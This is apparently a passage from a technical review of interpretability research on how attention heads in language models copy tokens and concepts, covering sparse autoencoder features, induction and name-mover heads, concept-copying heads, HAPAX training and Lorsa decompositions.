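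Only 14 heads had ten closely related top features, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They confirmed both behaviors on artificial prompts without using an autoencoder. For each task, removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. Copying digits is lexical copying, but predicting link characters probably isn't, since those characters needn't have appeared before. So one can't count lexical features by finding the copying heads and assuming they write only copied tokens.

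### When the source and current tokens are the same

In layer 3, Kissane and colleagues found many features that are active on repeated tokens. DFA attributes the activation of these features to the earlier copy of the token, whereas it attributes the activation of an induction feature to the token after that copy. The decoder weights point to head 3.0, and eight of this head's top ten features are of this kind.

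The top passages for such a feature can be hard to interpret. Suppose they all contain a second "Flores", and DFA always points to the first. The feature might mean "this token is 'Flores'", "'Flores' appeared before", "'Flores' is a repeat" or simply "this token is a repeat". All four labels fit, because the source token and the current token are the same. Four kinds of text would separate them:

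| Text at the position tested | "This token is 'Flores'" | "'Flores' appeared before" | "'Flores' is a repeat" | "This token is a repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Flores" | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Second "Flores" | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| First "Ruiz", after one "Flores" | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Second "Ruiz", no "Flores" | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

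Top passages usually cover only the second row. DFA traces the activation to an earlier position, but this doesn't rule out the first label. A head that matches identical tokens might attend to its own position when there is no earlier copy. It would then read much the same value vector, so the feature could also be active on a first "Flores". The "of" features of head 0.1 are ambiguous in the same way, because Wang and colleagues identified 0.1 as a duplicate-token head. These features could mean "this token is 'of'" or "'of' has appeared again", and in ordinary English "of" has nearly always appeared before.

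Feature 7803 in layer 3 is active on a repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and" or "or". The repeated token can be almost anything. The top passages include repeats of "Flores", "Mandarin", "tablets" and "Rat", which rules out a single-token label. The match can be loose, as the earlier copy of "tablets" is "tablet". The paper's label for the feature places the earlier copy before "and", while the figure caption places it after. The passages support the caption, since they include "and Flores", "or tablet" and "and Mandarin".

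### Two induction heads in one layer

The induction features in GPT-2 small resemble the "board" feature in GELU-2L. One layer-5 feature predicts a hyphen when the current token appeared earlier with a hyphen after it. DFA points to that earlier hyphen, and the decoder weights point to head 5.5.

The researchers also repeated their automatic search in layer 6. Head 6.9, an induction head, had a decoder share of at least 50% for 158 features, of which 117 passed the induction test. The pass rate was about the same as in GELU-2L, but the 117 features are only 0.5% of the layer's dictionary, counting dead features, compared with 2.7% for the 450 in GELU-2L. The two searches used different thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

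Layer 5 contains a second hyphen feature, this one from head 5.1. In all its top passages, at least two tokens before the hyphen match the earlier text, and in one passage four do. For head 5.5, usually only one token matches. Kissane and colleagues took this as a hint about why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Head 5.1 might specialise in long prefixes, copying "C" only after the sequence "A B", while head 5.5 needs only "B".

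A test without the autoencoder used random tokens to measure each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would copy. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with a one-token prefix and rose above 0.7 with longer prefixes. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one token.

They then took real passages with a long prefix and replaced one token with a random one, so that only the token just before the prediction still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. This second test is more convincing because it uses ordinary text and changes only the length of the match. Two further checks supported this result. Head 5.1 raised the correct token's logit much more when the prefix was long, and in a random sample of text, most of its strong attention went to long-prefix cases.

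*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a write-up of a two-week research sprint, reports no clear difference between the induction heads of GPT-2 small. The project trained autoencoders on the queries and keys of head 5.1, which determine where it attends. Typical query features meant "I am X", and typical key features meant "I follow X". These features describe one-token matches, so they could easily have missed a preference for two-token matches. In one example, "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", head 5.1 put 0.63 of its attention on "urs". Only "D" matches exactly, but the head may treat the similar tokens "Mr" and "Mrs" as a loose match. The autoencoders reproduced only 0.13 of that attention, so they lost much of what determines where the head attends.

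Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both copy tokens, but at different times. Each head has its own 64 coordinates in the concatenated $z$ vector, so the dictionary can have two features for the same token, such as one for hyphens that head 5.1 copies and another for hyphens that head 5.5 copies. When the prefix is long, both features should be active. The number of lexical features in a layer can therefore exceed the number of different tokens that its heads copy.

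### Names and suppressed words

In the later layers, Kissane and colleagues found features that predict a name from the context. DFA attributes these features to earlier mentions of the name, mainly through heads 9.9 and 9.6, both name movers in the IOI circuit. They found relatively many such features among the first 30 random ones they inspected, though they gave no count, and suggested that name copying might explain a surprisingly large part of what the late attention layers do.

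Neuronpedia lists a layer-9 feature that predicts "John". Head 9.9 accounts for 42% of its decoder weights and head 9.6 for 13%. Measured by squared length, which gives small slices less weight, head 9.9 accounts for about 83%. The feature raises "John" by 7.06 and also raises "Johnston", "Johns" and "Johnson". A similar feature on Neuronpedia raises "Ni" by 10.06, followed by "Nic", "Nich" and "Nik". It also raises "Nickel", which suggests that spelling matters more here than whether the word is a name. A layer-10 feature on Neuronpedia raises "Ty", "Typh", "Ly" and "Dy". Its largest share comes from head 10.10, at 23%, followed by heads 10.1 at 17% and 10.0 at 15%.

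The automatic labels on these pages are misleading. GPT-4o mini labelled the "Ni" feature "mentions of individuals or proper nouns" and the "Ty" feature "historical figures related to science and their contributions". Its label for the "John" feature refers to notable individuals, "particularly in political contexts". The labelling method appears to use only the tokens on which a feature is active and how strongly it is active on them. A name-mover feature is active just before the name, often in a passage about people, so the labels describe people and omit the copied token. The "John" feature also has a second label, from a method designed for attention heads, which mentions "John". These few pages aren't a random sample, but they show how a count based on automatic labels could classify clearly lexical features as semantic.

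Suppression features in layer 10 have the opposite effect on the logits. DFA attributes the "paper" feature to an earlier "paper", and the feature strongly lowers the logit of "paper". The top head is 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues had identified by other means. At least for some words, the autoencoder represents suppression as a separate feature rather than merging it with the output of a copying head.

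### Outputs that aren't copies

Some features depend on an earlier token but predict a different one. The feature for "16" is active in numbered lists, legal citations, dates and a mention of the television show "16 and Pregnant", which have almost nothing in common except the number. DFA traces the activation to an earlier "16" in nearly every top passage. According to Neuronpedia, the feature raises "17" by 4.45, "18" by 3.44 and "16" itself by 3.13. Half of its decoder weights, or about 93% by squared length, belong to head 9.1. The automatic label, "references to historical figures and their accomplishments", is again wrong.

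Head 9.1 is a successor head, a type that *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Given a token from an ordered series, a successor head raises the score of the next one, so "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "January" to "February". A head qualifies if it ranks the correct successor above every other member of the series for more than half the tokens tested. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, copying accounted for a negligible share of the cases on ordinary text where the successor head contributed most to the right answer.

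A feature for "16" is lexical if its activation depends on that token, even though the output isn't a copy. But the head may handle numbers more abstractly. Gould and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B, because the successor head reads that output. They found features for the last digit of a number, so "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a feature. They also trained a probe to detect these digits using only numerals, and it was right for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters.

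If GPT-2 small's successor head wrote only such shared features, the "16" feature should also raise "27" and "July". Neither is among the ten tokens it raises most, so the feature seems specific to 16. It could still represent the number rather than the token. Replacing "16" with "sixteen" in a text would help distinguish the two, because a source-token feature should then switch off.

Another borderline feature, also in layer 9, predicts "half" after phrases such as "two and a". "Half" needn't have appeared earlier, so the head isn't copying it. If any number before "and a" activates the feature, its source is a class of words rather than one token, so it doesn't count as a source-token feature. It would still be lexical if features were classified by output, because it predicts one particular token.

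Kissane and colleagues were surprised to find this feature in an attention layer, because recognising a combination of words seemed more like a task for an MLP. However, the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues predict "mind" after "keep … in" with attention alone, and predicting "half" after "two and a" could work similarly.

### The role of "and" in the IOI task

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification but couldn't explain the positional signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. In *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for that signal among the layer 5 features. Hundreds of these features were active at the second mention of the repeated name in at least one of 100 prompts. The researchers set each of those to zero in turn, and for only three did this lower the average logit gap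 between the two names by more than 0.2.

All three features are active on repeated tokens and come mainly from induction head 5.5. Two matter when the repeated name first came before "and", as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They appear to indicate that the token is a repeat and that it came before "and" last time. The third matters when the order is "Mary and John", and it appears to indicate that the token came after "and" last time. This led to the hypothesis that the positional signal is only which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

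In two experiments, the researchers replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name's second mention with outputs from altered sentences. They measured the logit gap on a scale where 100% is the normal gap and 0% is the gap with these outputs set to zero. In the first experiment, they changed all the names, added a sentence at the beginning and put extra text between the two mentions, but left the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93%. In the second, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

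The first result rules out Wang and colleagues' guess that the main signal was the distance between the mentions. The second counts against a general signal such as "this was the first name in the sentence", since the order of the names hadn't changed. But the signal can't depend only on the exact word "and", or the second figure would be close to zero. Other replacements kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). "Plus" is arguably the closest in meaning to "and", so the features may respond partly to words with a similar function. The names and distances could also act as a backup when "and" is missing.

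The signal is lexical in the sense that changing a single word, other than the names, removes more than half of it. When the order is "John and Mary", we would expect ordinary induction to produce a feature for a token that came before "and" last time, because "and" follows the first "John". When the order is "Mary and John", "went" follows the first "John", so the head must get the information about "and" in some other way, perhaps from what earlier layers have written at that position.

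The signal is also relational. It works equally well for any name, and later heads use it to choose between two places in the sentence. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* traced one such route through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. In sentences like "John and Mary", the features for a name that came before "and" increase attention to the name after "and", which is the right answer. With "Mary and John", the features for a name that came after "and" reduce attention to the name after "and", which is now the wrong answer. So the S-inhibition heads sometimes promote the right name as well as inhibiting the wrong one. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores along this route.

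Anyone counting lexical features would have to decide how to classify cases like the features for "John and Mary", which are about "and" when sorted by source token but are pointers when sorted by function. A researcher who tested these features by changing only the names would find no dependence on any token.

### Where the autoencoders lose information

The researchers could trace the positional signal because the autoencoders for layers 1 to 6 reconstruct the relevant information well. Replacing one of these layers' outputs with its reconstruction leaves the average logit gap on IOI close to normal. In layers 0, 7 and 8, the replacement lowers the gap noticeably. In layers 9 to 11, it raises the gap but also moves the model's predictions as a whole well away from the original ones.

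The layer 0 autoencoder recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text, the highest figure of any layer, yet it discards information the model needs for indirect object identification (IOI). Loss recovered, the usual measure of quality, is an average, so it can be high even when an autoencoder discards something the model uses only occasionally.

The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the late-layer autoencoders are missing features for copy suppression. The negative name movers normally lower the logit of "Mary", so a reconstruction without their output would make the gap too large, which matches the results. A more general explanation is that the middle layers use a few widely useful features, such as "I am a repeat", while the late layers need a separate feature for each of many names. Each name is rare, so an autoencoder is trained on few examples of it.

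The dashboards give an idea of how rarely lexical features are active. The "John" feature is active on about one token in 2,700, and John is a very common name. The "Ni" feature is active on one token in 20,000. A feature for a much rarer name might not be active once in 100,000 inputs, and would then count as dead even if it worked perfectly. If this explanation is right, lexical features are the most likely to be missing from the late dictionaries, and even a perfect count of the features present would underestimate how much of these layers' output is token copying.

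## Copying meaning as well as tokens, 2024–2025

Attention layers may also move information that doesn't belong to any one token. Kissane and colleagues studied two features in GELU-2L that seem to carry such information, both from the same dictionary as the "board" feature. One is active in questions that start with "Which", and the other in texts about pets.

### A question word and a topic

The "Which" feature is active for a short stretch of text, until the question ends. To check the label, the researchers wrote a program that flags the first ten tokens after "Which", or fewer if punctuation comes first. The program flagged nearly all the positions where the feature was strongly active. At medium strengths, all the mismatches were questions with a lowercase "which", so the program was at fault rather than the label. The feature mainly raises the logits of question marks.

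Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in this feature, whereas a single head produces almost all of the "board" feature. All three read mainly from "Which", but in a text with two questions, head 1.7 attended most to the later "Which", while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. Across 10 million tokens, source positions containing "Which" explained more than 50% of the variance, and more than 95% for activations above 2.

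That makes it a source-token feature, if we count "Which" and "which" as the same word. It isn't a copying feature, because the heads read "Which" and predict a question mark. Kissane and colleagues also use a text containing "Which" to illustrate a feature labeled "I am in a question", which may be the same feature under a broader name. Replacing "Which" with "What" would help settle which label is better, since the feature should stay active only if the broader label is right.

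The pet feature stays active through most of a text and raises the logits of words such as "dog", "pet" and "canine". It depends mostly on one head, 1.1, which attends to earlier pet words. The researchers listed such words by hand and added up the contributions to the feature's activation from their positions. These explained most of the variance in the activation, and more than 90% for activations above 2.

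Kissane and colleagues found topic features like this in every model they studied, including Gemma-2B. In GPT-2 small, the top ten features of head 5.10 each seem to respond to a particular context and raise the logits of related words.

There are two ways to read the pet feature. It may be a topic feature, in which case the head moves something that all pet words have in common. Or it may be a pooled list of tokens. On that reading the head copies individual words, and the autoencoder doesn't have enough features to give "dog", "canine" and "veterinary" one each. Dooms and Wilhelm found such sharing among less common tokens in the residual stream. The two readings give different predictions for some texts:

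| Text | Topic feature | Pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog needed a new collar" | Active | Active |
| "She clipped on the lead, and he barked all the way to the park" | Active | Inactive |
| "He bought a hot dog at the stadium" | Inactive | Active |

The 90% figure doesn't distinguish between them, because nearly every ordinary text about pets contains a listed word. The label check slightly supports the list, because the program flagged only tokens that come after a listed word and matched the strong activations well. Strong activation in a pet text without any of those words would have counted as a mismatch, but there can't have been many such texts.

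Even the second text might not settle the question. If the feature is active, DFA could trace it to "lead" and "barked", and one could argue that these words were already on the list. A feature for a long list of related words is hard to distinguish from a feature for a topic. The third text is a better test because the first layer has already added some context to the vector at "dog". If the feature is much less active for the "dog" in "hot dog" than for "dog" meaning the animal, the head is moving more than the token's identity.

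In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) ran an experiment similar to the second test, but on different models. They collected sentences that describe something without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" for France. Using only these sentences, they trained a separate autoencoder on each attention head's output. Then they gave the model the name of a class and compared the 32 most active features with the 32 most often active on sentences about that class. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

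The autoencoders can't have learned these features from the class names, because the names never appeared in their training text. But some of the shared features may be common to all animals. Saurez and colleagues also used the features to sort sentences into classes. In Llama-3-8B, the best head put 92% of the animal sentences into the right one of six classes, although choosing the best of 1,024 heads somewhat inflates this figure. In GPT-2 small, the best head got 27% right, compared with 17% for guessing. These results are decent evidence that heads in larger models carry meanings without the matching word, but we can infer little from them about a two-layer model like GELU-2L.

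### Two routes for copying a word

Induction heads copy one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", a kind of bird, might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, asked whether some heads copy such a word as a whole. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and their method has four steps:

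1. Write a clean prompt that contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens followed by "w".
2. Write a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output in the clean prompt at the last random token before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.
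4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

The head writes at the position just before "w", which is one position too early to predict "ax" directly. Copying only "w" would not help predict "ax", since both prompts already contain the final "w". If the probability of "ax" rises, presumably the head has carried information about the rest of the word and later layers have used it.

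Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of multi-token names and phrases, 1,024 in this experiment, and let $c_2$ be the second token of one of them. The concept-copying score of head $h$ is the average increase:

$$\text{Concept}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with } h \text{ inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big)$$

For the token-copying score, random tokens $r$ take the place of the word, and the measurement is of the first one, at the position where the head writes:

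$$\text{Token}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted, with } h \text{ inserted}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big)$$

A head could get a high concept score by copying a list of tokens, such as "w, ax, wing", rather than a meaning. To check this, Feucht and colleagues also measured effects for the second token of a random sequence. In all four models, the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names and phrases. This is evidence against a general ability to copy lists, but a head might still copy the spelling of a familiar word.

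The effects of single heads are also tiny. In Llama-2-7B, head 14.1 has the highest concept score, about ten times that of the next head, but it raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but most of the evidence about what these heads do comes from experiments on many of them at once.

Token-copying and concept-copying heads attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept-copying heads attend to "ane", the last token, where earlier work suggests that models gather the meaning of the whole word. Across all heads, the token score correlates at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept score correlates at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. Some heads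 do both, such as head 11.2, which has the third-highest token score but also attends to the ends of words.

This could mislead anyone who labels features by their source token. If a concept head wrote a feature for "windowpane", DFA would attribute it to "ane". But the feature should be inactive when "ane" ends another word, because the head also reads what earlier layers have stored at that position.

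### Removing each kind of head

To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals or exact copies. One version used random tokens instead of words. The researchers left out pairs that begin with the same token, such as a French word and its English cognate, so copying the first token couldn't give the right translation. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of one kind with averages.

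In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalise words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Much worse |

General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, because each removal leaves intact the task that the other ruins. The model can still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. The contrast was weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with translation.

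The researchers then removed the top 32 token heads, about 3% of the model's heads, and asked it to copy whole sentences, but it paraphrased them. For example, "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and other phrases moved to different places in the sentence. Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single expression that does the same job. The other models also changed or garbled the code, but none produced an equivalent version. So without these heads, a model can still preserve much of a text's meaning, but it loses the exact wording.

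Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave broadly similar results on the list tasks, although removing concept heads from OLMo also hurt nonsense copying. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. Removing its token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms, though it could still copy and capitalise English words fairly well. Its paraphrases stayed close to the original text when the researchers removed 16 token heads, but drifted far from it when they removed 32. The researchers had no good explanation, but noted that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. It may not have fully separated the two kinds of copying.

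### The same word in another language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should convey the same meaning in any language the model knows. Feucht and colleagues tested this with two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. One asked Llama-2-7B to translate a word such as "child" from Spanish into Italian, and the other asked for a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They inserted the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the first prompt into the end of the second. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, roughly the same number at which removing concept heads most clearly separated the model's performance on translation from its performance on nonsense copying.

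The answer came out in Chinese, so the heads can't have been carrying only the Spanish or Italian tokens. This is the best evidence so far of a copying head whose output isn't lexical. However, the heads might carry something close to the English word, which later layers then translate. Feucht and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that the concepts inside language models may lean toward English. "Niño" and "bambino" would still share an English-based code, so it wouldn't be tied to the token in the prompt, but it would be less abstract than a pure meaning.

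Another group, called function vector heads, carries information about which task to perform. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model gave the same word in English instead of Russian. The same procedure didn't make it switch from Chinese to Italian, so the effect depends on the languages. The two groups overlap, since the head with the highest concept score in each Llama model is also the top function vector head. One head can therefore contribute to both the word and the task, and an autoencoder would need separate features for them.

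### Why the OV circuit matters

Since concept heads attend to the ends of words, their output might be different only because they read from different positions. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, removed attention from the question by using only the OV matrices. For a set of heads $H$ in Llama-2-7B, they added these matrices together:

$$L_H = \sum_{h \in H} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}$$

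Multiplying a word's vector by $L_H$ gives roughly what those heads would move if they attended to that word. The researchers built one matrix from the top 80 concept heads and another from the top 80 token heads. They then tried analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to China", which should satisfy

$$L_H\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L_H\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L_H\,x_{\text{China}} \approx L_H\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

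An answer counted as correct if the right word's vector was closer to the result than any other word's vector in the task. Accuracy reached 80% with the concept matrix, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The token matrix did better when the answer depended on spelling, as in "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either matrix, perhaps because a plural changes both the meaning and the spelling. Verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token matrix.

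Both matrices receive the same word vectors, so the difference must come from the OV circuits. Each matrix combines 80 heads from several layers, so the result does not show that any single concept head ignores spelling. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix beat the sum over all heads in the model. But the overall pattern is hard to explain if every copying head moves the same kind of information.

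This narrows the claim about lexical features to copying heads whose OV circuits carry the identity of the source token. Concept heads seem close to the exception in the violin and cello example, where the OV circuit discards the difference between the two words, so both produce the same feature even when attention is sharp.

### Training without a reward for copying

Concept copying might develop out of token copying. In OLMo-2-7B, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

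Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by training a model with much less reason to copy. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the model's error wherever an induction head could have supplied the answer. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the positions it ignores are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

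When a pair of tokens repeats, the model gets no training signal for predicting the second token. The second time "Harry Potter" appears, for example, it gets no signal for "Potter" but still gets one for "Harry". A head that copies likely words without matching the token before them therefore still has some use.

The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which ignored 31.7% of the positions. HAPAX cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66%. After 5,000 steps, a control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model scored 13.3%, so losing nearly a third of the training signal didn't cause the drop. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with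 only one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, six in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues then tested in-context learning on 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to work out an answer instead of finding it in the prompt. After five examples of countries and their capitals, for instance, it must name the capital of a sixth country. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples anyway, so the researchers also ran a version that excludes it:

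| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples never contain the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

So abstractive learning still appeared despite the loss of most inductive copying, and at about the same point in training. In the second version, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. But part of this advantage probably comes from HAPAX being less likely to copy a wrong answer. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model's score fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right label was missing from the examples, which suggests it was mostly repeating labels it had seen.

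These results are limited because both models did poorly on many tasks, with average accuracy of about 4% and 6% on translation, and because most of the analysis compares one training run of each kind. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignores repeats of similar tokens, or 52.5% of all positions. It did worse than the ordinary model overall, averaging 10.9% with standard examples and 12.8% without the answer, but better on translation, at 7.9%.

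The study also weakens an older argument about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th tokens. On this measure, the ordinary model improved suddenly when induction heads formed, while the HAPAX model got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The sudden improvement therefore seems to reflect copying more than in-context learning in general.

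Concept heads still formed in the HAPAX model. Its concept-copying scores, ranked from highest to lowest, followed much the same curve as the ordinary model's. Strong token copying therefore doesn't seem necessary for concept copying to develop, though HAPAX didn't remove token copying completely.

HAPAX could also be used to test the claim that autoencoder features like "'board' is next by induction" come from heads that copy tokens. If the claim is true, an autoencoder trained on the HAPAX model should contain far fewer of these features, while features that depend on concept heads should remain.

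### Autoencoders for concept heads

No published study appears to train sparse autoencoders on concept heads separately. Kissane and colleagues trained on all of a layer's heads together. Saurez and colleagues trained one autoencoder per head, but they didn't select heads for concept copying or compare them with token-copying heads.

Researchers could easily mistake a concept head's features for lexical ones. As with tokens, a large enough dictionary could give each common concept its own feature. In English text, a feature for the concept "windowpane" would be active in nearly the same passages as a feature for the word. The two would differ only when the text used a synonym or switched to another language.

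It is also unclear how many such features to expect in the most closely studied dictionaries, which come from GPT-2 small. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads in models at least 50 times that size, and the model with the least training separated token copying from concept copying least clearly. Attention outputs in small models may therefore be more lexical than those in large ones. To check this in a large model, researchers could train one autoencoder on the top 80 concept heads of Llama-2-7B and another on the top 80 token heads, then count how many features in each stay active when a translation replaces the source word.

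## Decomposing attention by both source and destination, 2025–2026

An attention-output autoencoder receives the vector that an attention layer produces at a single destination. That vector can show that a head has copied "board", but not which position the head copied it from. DFA recovers the source position afterwards but doesn't explain why the head attended there. The autoencoder also doesn't assign its features to heads, and different heads can produce the same feature in different texts.

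In 2025 and 2026, several groups built decompositions that cover the source position as well as the destination, and some of these also model the attention. These methods still find many token features, which suggests that the features don't appear only because researchers were looking at the destination alone. But the methods share a design choice that encourages such features, which weakens this evidence.

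Assigning features to heads is the easiest of these problems to fix. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) gives each head its own encoder in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each feature therefore belongs to one head, but the encoders still receive only the heads' outputs at the destination.

### Thousands of heads that each write one direction

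He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, imitated each attention layer with a much larger set of much simpler heads. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), has about 6,000 of these simple heads, or units, for each layer of Pythia-160M, in place of the original 12. For Llama-3.1-8B it has about 32,000 per layer in place of 32. In each unit $h$, one vector $w_v^h$ reads a single number at every source position, and another vector $w_o^h$ is the only direction the unit can write:

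$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{o}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

A unit moves one number, so it can convey only how much of one thing is present at the source, whereas an ordinary head in Pythia-160M moves 64 numbers at once, enough to distinguish many tokens. At each position, only the units with the largest activations $z_i^h$ contribute to the output (64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama). The first sum also shows which source positions an activation came from, much as DFA does for an autoencoder.

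Lorsa is trained to make $\hat{o}_i$ match the output of the original layer. An autoencoder receives that output as its input, but Lorsa has to compute it from the residual stream, which also requires computing the attention weights. This task is harder, and Lorsa's error is higher than that of an autoencoder trained on the same layer.

He and colleagues wanted to make the QK circuits one-dimensional too, but performance fell sharply when they used fewer than the original 64 dimensions. They kept all 64 and had groups of 64 units share one QK circuit, which gives 96 separate QK circuits in each layer of Pythia. These circuits aren't just copies of the originals, since Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it learned its own QK weights from a random start, compared with 12.4% when the original weights were held fixed.

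### A unit for "you"

One unit in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". He et al. trained autoencoders on the layer's input and output to find out what each part of the unit responds to. They removed features from the input to see which removals changed the unit's attention, and compared feature directions with the unit's value and output vectors.

| Part of the unit | Position | Most closely related features |
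|---|---|---|
| Query | Destination | "The current token is X" |
| Key | Source | "The previous token is X" and "the current token is 'you'" |
| Value | Source | "The current token is 'you' or 'your'" |
| Output | Destination | A feature that raises the logit of "you" |

Here X is one of several tokens that often come before "you", such as "with", "thank" or "do". If a text contains "thank you" and later "thank", the unit attends from the second "thank" to the earlier "you". This is the same circuit as in the "Harry Potter" example, with "you" in place of "Potter", but here it has labels for both the source and the destination. An attention-output autoencoder would find only the last row of the table.

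On the key side, this unit's attention depends on the attended token being "you" as well as on the token before it, whereas a textbook induction head's depends only on the token before. The unit shares its QK circuit with 63 others, so they probably attend more strongly to "you" too, though He and colleagues don't report what those units do.

Two of the original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to the unit. Both are induction heads, but head 5.0 matters far more for induction in general. It scored 4.00 on the path-patching measure that He and colleagues used, while head 5.7 scored 0.62. A researcher who studied only the strongest induction head would have missed about half of the mechanism for this token.

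### Tokens, word classes and topics

The search also turned up units for the other copying behaviours. One attends to the earlier subject of a passage and suppresses its repetition, as a copy-suppression head does. Others follow particular previous tokens, continue number sequences or attend only to the first token of the text. He and colleagues list 20 interpretable units from Pythia-160M, with automatically generated labels. A selection gives an idea of the range:

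| What the label mentions | Examples |
|---|---|
| Particular words | Induction for "ve"; "the previous token is 'make'"; "the previous token is 'can' or 'could'"; predicts "Four" or "Five" |
| A class of words | Induction for last names; abbreviations in parentheses; years of birth and death |
| A language or topic | Russian words; induction in Italian; Apple and its products |

Eight of the 20 labels name particular words. The list is a selection of units that were easy to interpret, so it can't be used to estimate the share of units that are lexical, but it shows that token-specific units still appear when the method models the source as well as the destination.

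The unit for last names is hard to classify because it writes only one direction, so it can barely convey which last name it read. It presumably adds something like "a last name comes next", while other units supply the name itself. If so, the layer copies a particular token, but this unit's contribution isn't specific to any token.

Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B provides a clearer case. Given "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the final position:

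- one responds to numbers from 27 to 43
- one responds to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6
- one responds to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8

Only the number 36 fits all three units, and another three identify 62 in the same way. The heads have in effect copied each token's identity, yet none of the six units is specific to a single token. He et al. report very similar groupings in autoencoder features. So even exact copying doesn't guarantee token-specific features, at least for tokens that can be grouped by obvious properties, as numbers can.

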